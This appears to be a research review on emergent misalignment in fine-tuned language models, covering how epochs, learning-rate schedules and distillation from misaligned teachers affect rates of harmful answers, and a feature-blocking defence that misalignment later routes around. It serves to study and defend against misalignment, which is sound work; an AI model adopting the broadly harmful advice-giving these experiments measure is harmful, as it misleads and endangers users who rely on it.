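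Asking for a different answer format can change how harmful a model's answers are. Zhang and colleagues asked a Qwen model trained on insecure code how to make a quick buck. Its answers averaged 79.8 out of 100 for harmlessness when they asked plainly and 96.6 when they asked for JSON. They also found that training on highly upvoted chemistry answers from an internet forum caused some broad misalignment, so a study of extra epochs needs a control model trained for just as long on good answers.

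### Three epochs with a misaligned teacher

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed epoch-by-epoch figures. They are for subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through text that looks harmless. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on harmful answers to make 12 misaligned "teachers", each trained on one combination of subject (medicine, finance or sports) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising).

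Each teacher then answered 240 harmless prompts on other topics, five times each, and a judge model removed any answer that scored poorly for alignment or coherence. The "students" were fresh copies of the original model, which trained for three epochs by one of three methods:

- In ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the student learns to predict the teacher's remaining answers.
- In off-policy teacher distillation (OPTD), the student trains on the same answers but matches the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token.
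- In on-policy distillation (OPD), the student writes its own answers, and the teacher only supplies the probability it would have given to each token.

The OPD loss on one answer is:

`loss = Σ (log p_student − log p_teacher)`

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, that token adds about 1.61 to the loss. The student learns to avoid wording to which the teacher gives a low probability, without being shown any text the teacher generated.

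The table shows the share of misaligned answers after each epoch. The Qwen figures are averages of the rates reported for the four teacher tasks.

| Student and method | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 31.9% | 33.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OPTD | 40.2% | 43.0% | 43.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OPD | 34.8% | 40.8% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, SFT | 25.1% | 30.5% | 31.2% |
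| Qwen3-14B, OPTD | 40.8% | 40.1% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, OPD | 34.0% | 39.4% | 41.3% |

Most of the misalignment was present after one epoch. With ordinary fine-tuning, Llama's misalignment rose by only 1.6 points over the next two epochs, which is too little to interpret. Askin and colleagues' main results give 29.8% for nominally the same set-up after three epochs, which differs from the three-epoch result in this comparison by more than twice that rise. Qwen's rise of about six points is more convincing, and nearly all of it came in the second epoch.

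OPD produced the largest increases, more than seven points in both models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, because the prompts repeat in each epoch while the student writes new answers to them. When the training text stayed fixed, the increases had mostly stopped by the second epoch. Removing the student's occasional bad answers before each update left Llama's rate at 39.6%, compared with 39.3% without the filter, so the student was not simply reinforcing those answers.

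More updates did not always produce more misalignment. In another comparison, Llama students trained for one epoch on answers to 7,500 mathematics problems, which took about twice as many updates as three epochs on the 240 general prompts. With ordinary fine-tuning, 25.6% of the mathematics students' answers were misaligned on a subset of the tests, compared with 57.6% for students trained on the general prompts and 6.7% for the original model.

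The full test behind these rates had 400 prompts for each of 12 combinations of subject and task. Only one combination matched the teacher's harmful training, which the student never saw. But every question concerned medicine, finance or sports, so the test measures harmful help with several kinds of request and would miss other signs of misalignment, such as a wish to rule the world. Students that train on harmless-looking answers may also respond to extra epochs differently from models that train directly on bad advice.

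### Training directly on bad advice

Models differ widely in how many epochs of training on bad advice they need to become broadly misaligned. "Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment" reports full fine-tuning of two models on datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips. Qwen-14B gave misaligned answers up to 36% of the time after a single epoch. Gemma-3-12B needed three epochs to reach 10% with any of the datasets, and more than 98% of its answers were still coherent. A test after one epoch would have made Gemma look more resistant than it was.

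Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked whether training choices can change how far bad advice spreads for a given amount of learning. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe medical or sports advice and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on the training subject and on others, such as cooking and home repairs. They converted each rate to a probit, the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area below it, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For each pair of subjects, the results fell close to a straight line:

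`probit(rate elsewhere) = α + β × probit(rate on the training subject)`

The line's slope, β, measures how much unsafe advice on other subjects rises with unsafe advice on the training subject. If later epochs replaced a general disposition with a rule specific to the training task, the model would drop below the line, because it would still often give unsafe advice on the training subject but less often on other subjects. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B for one to three epochs and report that training length mostly moved models along the line. Models trained for fewer epochs gave less unsafe advice on other subjects mainly because they had learned less of it on the training subject.

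The method can detect narrowing, because a model can leave the line. Updating only the last three layers of Qwen2.5-14B gave a lower slope than full fine-tuning for all ten pairs of subjects, by a median of 0.28. A model trained this way could learn the unsafe advice well but carry less of it over to other subjects.

The line also helps explain why broad misalignment can seem to arrive late. Take an invented line with α = −0.5 and β = 0.8:

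| Unsafe advice on the training subject | Unsafe advice elsewhere |
|---|---|
| 50% | 31% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 99% | 91% |

Going from 90% to 99% on the training task adds 21 points of misalignment outside it. A developer who watched only the training task would think little was still changing. Something similar may have happened in the insecure-code runs where misalignment appeared after the task was nearly complete, though Mukherjee and colleagues tested advice, not code.

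Their evidence on epochs is narrower than their evidence for the line. They varied the learning rate across six orders of magnitude in all five models, which probably accounts for most of the spread along the line, but varied epochs in only one model. With their default 2,048 examples and a batch size of 16, three epochs take 384 updates, about as many as one pass over 6,000 examples. They also excluded any test in which at least 25% of answers were degenerate, which is sensible but would remove a model that broke down under long training.

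### What a falling training loss predicts

Further epochs should usually increase misalignment if it rises as training loss falls, as Zhang and colleagues found in most of their runs. In their experiments with learning-rate schedules, the correlation between training loss and alignment score was 0.84 on 320 questions about harmful subjects and 0.51 on 200 everyday questions.

The paper compares ordinary cosine schedules, cosine schedules with restarts, and three kinds of cyclic schedule, in which the learning rate repeatedly rises and falls. The 29 set-ups it lists belong to a separate comparison of pretrained and fine-tuned models.

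Misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as the training loss fell, so each halving of the loss added about the same amount of misalignment. If a fall from 1.0 to 0.5 added ten points, a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 would add about another ten. If this pattern held, misalignment would climb steadily over many epochs, because memorisation can keep halving the training loss long after the model has learned the task.

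That prediction goes beyond the evidence. The schedule experiments lasted only about 300 updates. Training loss can also fall because the model recognises individual answers, which may affect its behaviour on other subjects less than learning to give bad advice does. Comparing two models with the same training loss, one trained with a single pass over many examples and the other with many passes over a few, would help settle this.

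### A defence that lasted one epoch

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to let a model learn bad financial advice without becoming broadly misaligned. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-describes a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 32 layers, they looked for features that made the original model misaligned when strengthened and made a misaligned model behave better when reversed. They chose 20 and penalised any movement in the harmful direction:

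`total loss = fine-tuning loss + λ × Σ (harmful movement of each feature)²`

The penalty is calculated relative to a frozen copy of the original model and does not apply to movement in the safe direction. The table shows how often models trained on about 5,900 examples of bad financial advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

| Penalty strength λ | Epochs | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
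| 0 (no defence) | 1 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 21% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 2.8% |
| 3,000 | 2 | about 32% |

The strongest penalty made 12% of answers incoherent, but freezing the layers after layer 20 largely avoided this and still cut misalignment to 3%. In both cases, the model continued to give bad financial advice.

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. After two epochs the misalignment rate was about 32%, well above the 21% seen after one epoch with a weaker penalty. The comparison isn't exact, because they also changed the learning-rate schedule. In the one-epoch runs, the learning rate fell linearly from 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ to zero, while in the longer runs it stayed at 3.75 × 10⁻⁵, the average of the falling schedule. The total learning rate over the first epoch was therefore about the same in both cases. The new schedule alone can't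 explain the return of misalignment, because misalignment kept growing from epoch to epoch while the learning rate stayed constant.

Misalignment seems to have returned through features that were not blocked. The penalty term stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 blocked features had not become active again. Freezing the later layers did not prevent the return. But when the researchers replaced the layer 20 activations with the original model's at each generated token, misalignment fell to zero and the answers remained coherent. The harmful signal must therefore have passed through other features at layer 20. A new search there found features with about 60% of the first set's power to induce and reverse misalignment. Blocking 100 features, including some of the new ones, kept misalignment lower throughout the longer runs.

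This is the best evidence that continued training can push a model towards broad misalignment. Soligo and colleagues argue that general harmfulness is the easier solution to learn. If so, a model held away from it should drift back, and this one did, even with the penalty still in place. The result is weaker evidence about training without a defence, because the undefended model had already reached 40% in one epoch.

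### Small effects and a missing transition

Two papers from July 2026 give reasons to distrust small differences between epochs. Nadaf, whose models gave few misaligned answers after 375 updates on code, found that the judge model used only about ten different alignment scores. A misalignment rate with a cut-off at 30 therefore depends heavily on how often the judge gives one particular score, which could account for a change of two or three points between epochs.

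Nadaf therefore relied mainly on the probability the model gave to a misaligned answer compared with an aligned one. Nadaf could predict from the first update which questions would shift most. The shift associated with this prediction was almost the same size after 20 updates as after 375. At least part of the change was therefore complete very early in the run, though that part also occurred in the models trained on code presented as educational.

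If broad misalignment emerged in a sudden transition, the number of epochs would matter only until training reached it. Earlier work reported such a transition in a very small LoRA adapter, whose weights abruptly changed direction. *An Emergent Mirage* looked for the same change in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by comparing the adapter's movement over the five steps before and after each checkpoint. The paper reports a sharp turn around step 200 of the first pass over bad financial advice, but misalignment did not change with it, and later phases of training had no comparable turn.

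In the length-matched runs, misalignment came back during a second pass over the bad advice. But there was a pass over good advice between the two, so the result doesn't show what a second epoch immediately after the first would have done.

### Whether the behaviour ever fades

Most published runs are too short to show a decline in broad misalignment. Askin and colleagues and Mukherjee and colleagues stopped at three epochs, and misalignment returned within two epochs in the case that Ustaomeroglu and Qu analysed most closely. Malíčková ran a ten-epoch sweep but measured only validation loss, which can't show whether a behaviour has faded.

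Other broad effects of fine-tuning peak and then fade, as out-of-domain reasoning did in the 32-epoch sweeps by Qi and colleagues and by Fesser and colleagues. Harmful behaviour may not follow this pattern, because a model needs less skill to give reckless advice than to solve an unfamiliar problem. If long training damaged a misaligned model's general ability, its answers would probably become less coherent before they became less harmful.

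Ren and colleagues' eight-epoch run on mathematics is a closer comparison because it made the model more willing to help with harmful requests. Compliance was higher at the end of the run than on average across the saved checkpoints. It may have peaked earlier, which an average would not show, but the change had not worn off after eight epochs.

If training favours the solution that needs the least storage, broad misalignment is most likely to fade when the dataset is very small. Testing this would require separate runs of up to 32 epochs on datasets of different sizes, evaluated on new questions both inside and outside the training subject.

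Changing the data removes broad misalignment far more reliably than repeating the same data has been shown to. Askin and colleagues took models that had become misaligned after one epoch of training on harmful answers and trained them for one more epoch on good answers. Good answers from almost any of the 12 combinations of subject and task brought misalignment close to zero, even when they had nothing in common with the harmful data.

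## Separating the effect of epochs from learning rate and schedule

Ustaomeroglu and Qu changed the learning-rate schedule when they trained their defended model for a second epoch, which made the one-epoch and two-epoch results hard to compare. Almost any comparison of epochs has this problem, because adding epochs to a fixed dataset also adds optimiser steps, stretches the schedule over a longer run and increases the total amount by which training can move the weights. Any of these changes can be mistaken for an effect of repeating the data.

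### Two epochs in a short run and in a long one

Take a dataset that gives 80 steps per epoch and a schedule that falls linearly to zero. Leaving out warm-up, the learning rate after t steps of a run planned for T steps is:

`learning rate = peak × (1 − t ÷ T)`

An eight-epoch run has 640 steps, so after two epochs, or 160 steps, its learning rate is still 75% of the peak. In a run planned for two epochs, the learning rate reaches zero at the same step.

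With the Adam optimiser, the size of an update is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the sum of the learning rates over all steps roughly measures how far training could have moved the weights. The real distance is smaller because updates in opposite directions cancel.

| | Eight-epoch run, after two epochs | Finished two-epoch run |
|---|---|---|
| Passes over the data | 2 | 2 |
| Steps | 160 | 160 |
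| Current learning rate | 75% of peak | 0 |
| Average learning rate so far | 87.5% of peak | 50% of peak |
| Summed learning rate, as steps at the peak rate | 140 | 80 |

The checkpoint's summed learning rate is 75% higher than the finished run's, and its most recent updates were large. The finished run ended with smaller and smaller updates, which usually let the weights settle.

Ren and colleagues trained one model for one epoch and another for two, both with a cosine schedule and a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵. They tested the second model halfway, when it had also trained for one epoch but its learning rate had not finished decaying. This checkpoint solved 36.3% of AIME24 problems, against 28.7% for the finished one-epoch run, and scored 66.2% against 58.6% on MMLU-Pro. The finished run's MMLU-Pro answers averaged 23,000 tokens, compared with 10,600 for the checkpoint. Its learning rate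 had decayed to near zero while it was still writing long, unproductive answers. On GPQA-Diamond, however, the finished run scored about two points higher than the checkpoint.

The planned length of a run also affects its start, because many projects set the warm-up as a share of the total steps. Ren and colleagues used 10%, so going from 8 to 16 epochs lengthened the warm-up from 64 steps to 128 and halved the learning rate at each early step. The table shows four of their runs after 20 steps, when each had processed the same number of examples.

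| Planned run | Learning rate at step 20 | Average GPQA answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 epochs, peak 5 × 10⁻⁵, falling | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 23,300 |
| 16 epochs, peak 5 × 10⁻⁵, falling | 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2,100 |
| 16 epochs, peak 5 × 10⁻⁵, constant after warm-up | 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,800 |
| 16 epochs, peak 10⁻⁴, constant after warm-up | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 22,100 |

Only the two runs with the higher learning rate at step 20 were producing very long answers by then. By step 40, answers in the other two had also grown to more than 20,000 tokens. Someone who compared only the step-20 checkpoints might conclude that planning a longer run avoids the early dip, when the dip had only come later.

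### Sixteen epochs with and without decay

Ren and colleagues ran these longer schedules to find when their mathematics training would start to do harm. The table gives the final scores. The second column is the summed learning rate, calculated from their settings and scaled so that the default run equals 1.

| Run | Summed rate | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
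| Base model | none | 14.7% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| 8 epochs, 5 × 10⁻⁵, falling | 1 | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| 16 epochs, 5 × 10⁻⁵, falling | 2 | 68.7% | 58.0% | 63.3% | 65.6% |
| 16 epochs, 5 × 10⁻⁵, constant | 3.8 | 64.7% | 54.7% | 62.3% | 60.9% |
| 16 epochs, 10⁻⁴, constant | 7.6 | 37.0% | 30.9% | 49.7% | 49.5% |

With a falling learning rate, sixteen epochs did about as well as eight or slightly better, except on IFEval. The IFEval score ended three points lower, but it had moved by up to five points between neighbouring checkpoints late in that run. With a constant rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, mathematics and science scores held up, while IFEval fell from 67.0% after ten epochs to 60.9% after sixteen.

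The broad decline occurred at the constant learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Scores in that run peaked after about four epochs, at 56.7% on AIME24 and 51.3% on LiveCodeBench, then fell by about 20 points on each. By the end, the model had overfitted on both in-domain and out-of-domain problems.

Part of this decline looks like instability. GPQA-Diamond accuracy was 42.3% after twelve epochs, 57.2% after fourteen and 49.7% after sixteen, and answer length fluctuated with it. A model that had permanently lost its science skills would not recover 15 points in two epochs. Coding scores fell more steadily, so instability is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

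The size of each update seems to have mattered more than the summed learning rate. The 10⁻⁴ run had nearly the same summed learning rate after eight epochs as the 5 × 10⁻⁵ constant run had after sixteen. But it scored 49.7% on AIME24, compared with 64.7% for the constant run, and 51.3% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 62.3%. Repetition can't explain that gap, because the worse model had seen each example fewer times.

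Extra epochs still did harm at the higher learning rate, since the scores kept falling after the fourth. This suggests that a rate can be tolerable for four epochs but too high for sixteen. Ren and colleagues did not try sixteen epochs at 10⁻⁴ with a decaying rate, so their test doesn't show whether decay would have prevented this decline. They also ran each 16-epoch setting only once.

### The same validation loss, very different behaviour

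*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* includes a single run that separates the effect of the schedule from that of the number of epochs. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the customer-support task for eight epochs at a constant learning rate and compared it with an eight-epoch run whose rate had decayed. Validation loss was almost the same, at 0.13 for the constant run and 0.14 for the decayed one. However, the constant run scored only 0.15 on IFEval, compared with 0.39 for the decayed run, and also did worse on the customer's task.

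Both models had seen every example eight times and taken the same number of steps, so neither repetition nor the step count accounts for the difference. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that part of the harm from long training comes from keeping the learning rate high. They call the result indicative because it rests on one run. The decayed run may have forgotten less because its weights moved less in total, or because its final small updates repaired earlier damage. Testing the decayed run just before its learning rate began to fall steeply would help distinguish these explanations.

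The schedule matters even when no example repeats. O'Neill and colleagues also compared constant and cosine schedules over one epoch, training Qwen3-8B with LoRA on two tasks at three batch sizes, for six comparisons at each peak learning rate. At 10⁻⁴, the constant schedule gave lower validation loss in all six. At 3 × 10⁻⁴ the two schedules were about equal, and at 10⁻³ the cosine schedule was better in all six. At 3 × 10⁻³, the constant runs became unstable and finished with a loss 1.7 to 5.0 higher than at their best checkpoint. The constant schedule helped only when the peak rate was too low, probably because it let the weights move further.

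These rates apply to LoRA. In the same study, the best rate was about 10⁻³ for LoRA and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning, so 10⁻⁴ was too low for LoRA and too high for full fine-tuning. A warning about "high learning rates" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the fine-tuning method.

### Learning as much with smaller updates

If large updates do extra damage, a model trained with small ones should forget less for the same amount of learning. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning four 1-billion-parameter models on assistant conversations at a range of learning rates. It held the rate constant after warm-up so that differences in decay could not affect the result. Among models that had reached the same training loss, those trained at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their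 internal activations had moved further from the original model's.

Rofin and colleagues explain this by how an update's size affects drift and loss. Larger updates make the activations drift roughly in proportion to their size, but each extra unit of movement lowers the loss by less. Suppose, for illustration, that an update of size 1 lowers the loss by 0.75 and an update of size 2 lowers it by 1. To lower the loss by 3, training needs four small updates, with a total drift of 4, or three large ones, with a total drift of 6. A model can therefore take more steps and still stay closer to where it started.

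Joshi and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models and tested whether extra epochs could replace a higher learning rate. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for two epochs on 4,046 examples of choosing software tools.

| Setting | Steps | Tool-use accuracy | Average on six earlier abilities | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | none | 41.2% | 65.0% | 73.3% |
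| Rate 10⁻⁵, batch size 16 | about 506 | 66.3% | 63.5% | 69.9% |
| Rate 5 × 10⁻⁵, batch size 64 | about 126 | 67.4% | 54.3% | 40.1% |

The second setting gained one more point on the new task than the first, but lost nine more on the old ones. It took a quarter as many steps at five times the learning rate, so its summed learning rate was only about a quarter higher. As in Ren and colleagues' stress test, a few large updates did more damage than many small ones.

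The gap was larger when Joshi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU questions for two epochs. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128, the average score on other abilities fell by 33 points. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16, it rose by half a point, and the model learned the new task better.

They then compared two epochs with three on a set of chemistry questions. At low learning rates, the third epoch slightly improved performance on the new task and hardly changed the other abilities, but the result was still worse on the new task than two epochs at a higher rate. Severe forgetting, where it occurred, began early in the run, so training for fewer epochs would not have prevented it. The comparison covers only one extra epoch, so it doesn't show what eight or sixteen would do.

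Lowering the learning rate doesn't always help. The ordinary fine-tuning run with the best balance gained 23 points on questions from the US bar exam and lost 10 on earlier abilities. Runs that lost no more than three points gained only seven. Ren and colleagues' low-rate runs also show that, at a low rate, a model can finish training before it recovers from the early dip.

Schreiber and Goldstein greatly reduced broad misalignment in GPT-4o by lowering the learning rate, with almost no loss of performance on the coding task. Zhang and colleagues, however, found no schedule that clearly did the same when the training data was bad financial advice.

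### A sweep that separates the explanations

A useful experiment has to vary epochs, steps and learning rate separately. Kopiczko and colleagues' grid of finished runs is a good starting point, but they tuned the learning rate only for one-epoch training. The stress test suggests that a rate chosen this way could be too high for a long run, so a sweep needs at least two learning rates.

Every run in the grid below uses a batch size of 32 and a learning rate that falls linearly to zero. The fixed-data arm trains on the same 3,200 examples for increasing numbers of epochs. The fixed-update arm always takes 400 steps but varies the number of examples. The lower peak learning rate is a quarter of the higher one. The last two columns give the learning rate summed over the run, expressed as the equivalent number of steps at the higher peak rate.

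| Examples × epochs | Arm | Steps | Sum at higher rate | Sum at lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 × 1 | Fixed data | 100 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 3,200 × 4 | Both | 400 | 200 | 50 |
| 3,200 × 16 | Fixed data | 1,600 | 800 | 200 |
| 12,800 × 1 | Fixed updates | 400 | 200 | 50 |
| 800 × 16 | Fixed updates | 400 | 200 | 50 |

With three random seeds, this makes 30 runs and 17,400 steps. More than half the steps go to the 3,200 × 16 runs. If the training examples are long, the runs may need more steps, because Ren and colleagues' model was still improving after 400 steps. Token accuracy on the training data can help set the length of the longest run.

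The choice of random seed matters most in short runs. Across Ren and colleagues' three seeds, GPQA-Diamond scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points after one epoch and 0.8 after eight. With so few seeds and so much variation in short runs, a gap of less than about six points between two of them could easily be chance.

Each finished model needs scores for in-domain performance, out-of-domain performance and coherence, which is the share of answers that are readable and complete. Some of the out-of-domain tests should require the model to write its own answers, because a sweep that relied on multiple-choice questions would miss most of the drop in performance. At Joshi and colleagues' highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests with model-written answers and by 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests.

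| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Out-of-domain scores are poor at 3,200 × 1 but equally good at 3,200 × 4 and 12,800 × 1 | The shortest run was under-trained and needed more updates, from new or repeated examples |
| 3,200 × 4 clearly beats 12,800 × 1 | Repetition helps at this update budget |
| From 3,200 × 4 to 3,200 × 16, in-domain scores hold, out-of-domain scores fall and answers stay coherent, at both rates | The longest run overfits by the out-of-domain measure |
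| The same fall appears only at the higher rate | The rate is too high for a run of that length |
| In-domain, out-of-domain and coherence scores all fall | The model is breaking down, and the task scores say little about what it learned |

The two rates also allow a comparison at equal summed learning rate, since the 3,200 × 4 run at the higher rate and the 3,200 × 16 run at the lower rate both have a sum of 200. If the longer run keeps more of the model's other abilities, the smaller updates have more than offset the effect of the extra passes. If it keeps fewer, the extra passes are probably causing harm beyond what the summed learning rate explains.

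For an unwelcome behaviour such as broad misalignment, the first row of the results table has the opposite interpretation. If a model behaves well at 3,200 × 1 but badly in both 400-step runs, the good result came from too few updates rather than resistance to the data. Using the sweep this way also requires a matching set of runs on good answers, which doubles the total to 60 runs.

On two further tasks, Joshi and colleagues found that three of their nine tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusals of harmful requests, were enough to choose the same settings as the full set.

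If only the 3,200 × 16 runs decline, the grid can't show whether repetition or the number of updates is the cause. The 800 × 16 runs provide limited evidence, because they make as many passes in a quarter of the steps but also use less data. The direct test is one pass over 51,200 different examples, which takes the same 1,600 steps. The 32-epoch studies by Qi and colleagues and by Fesser and colleagues lack this control.
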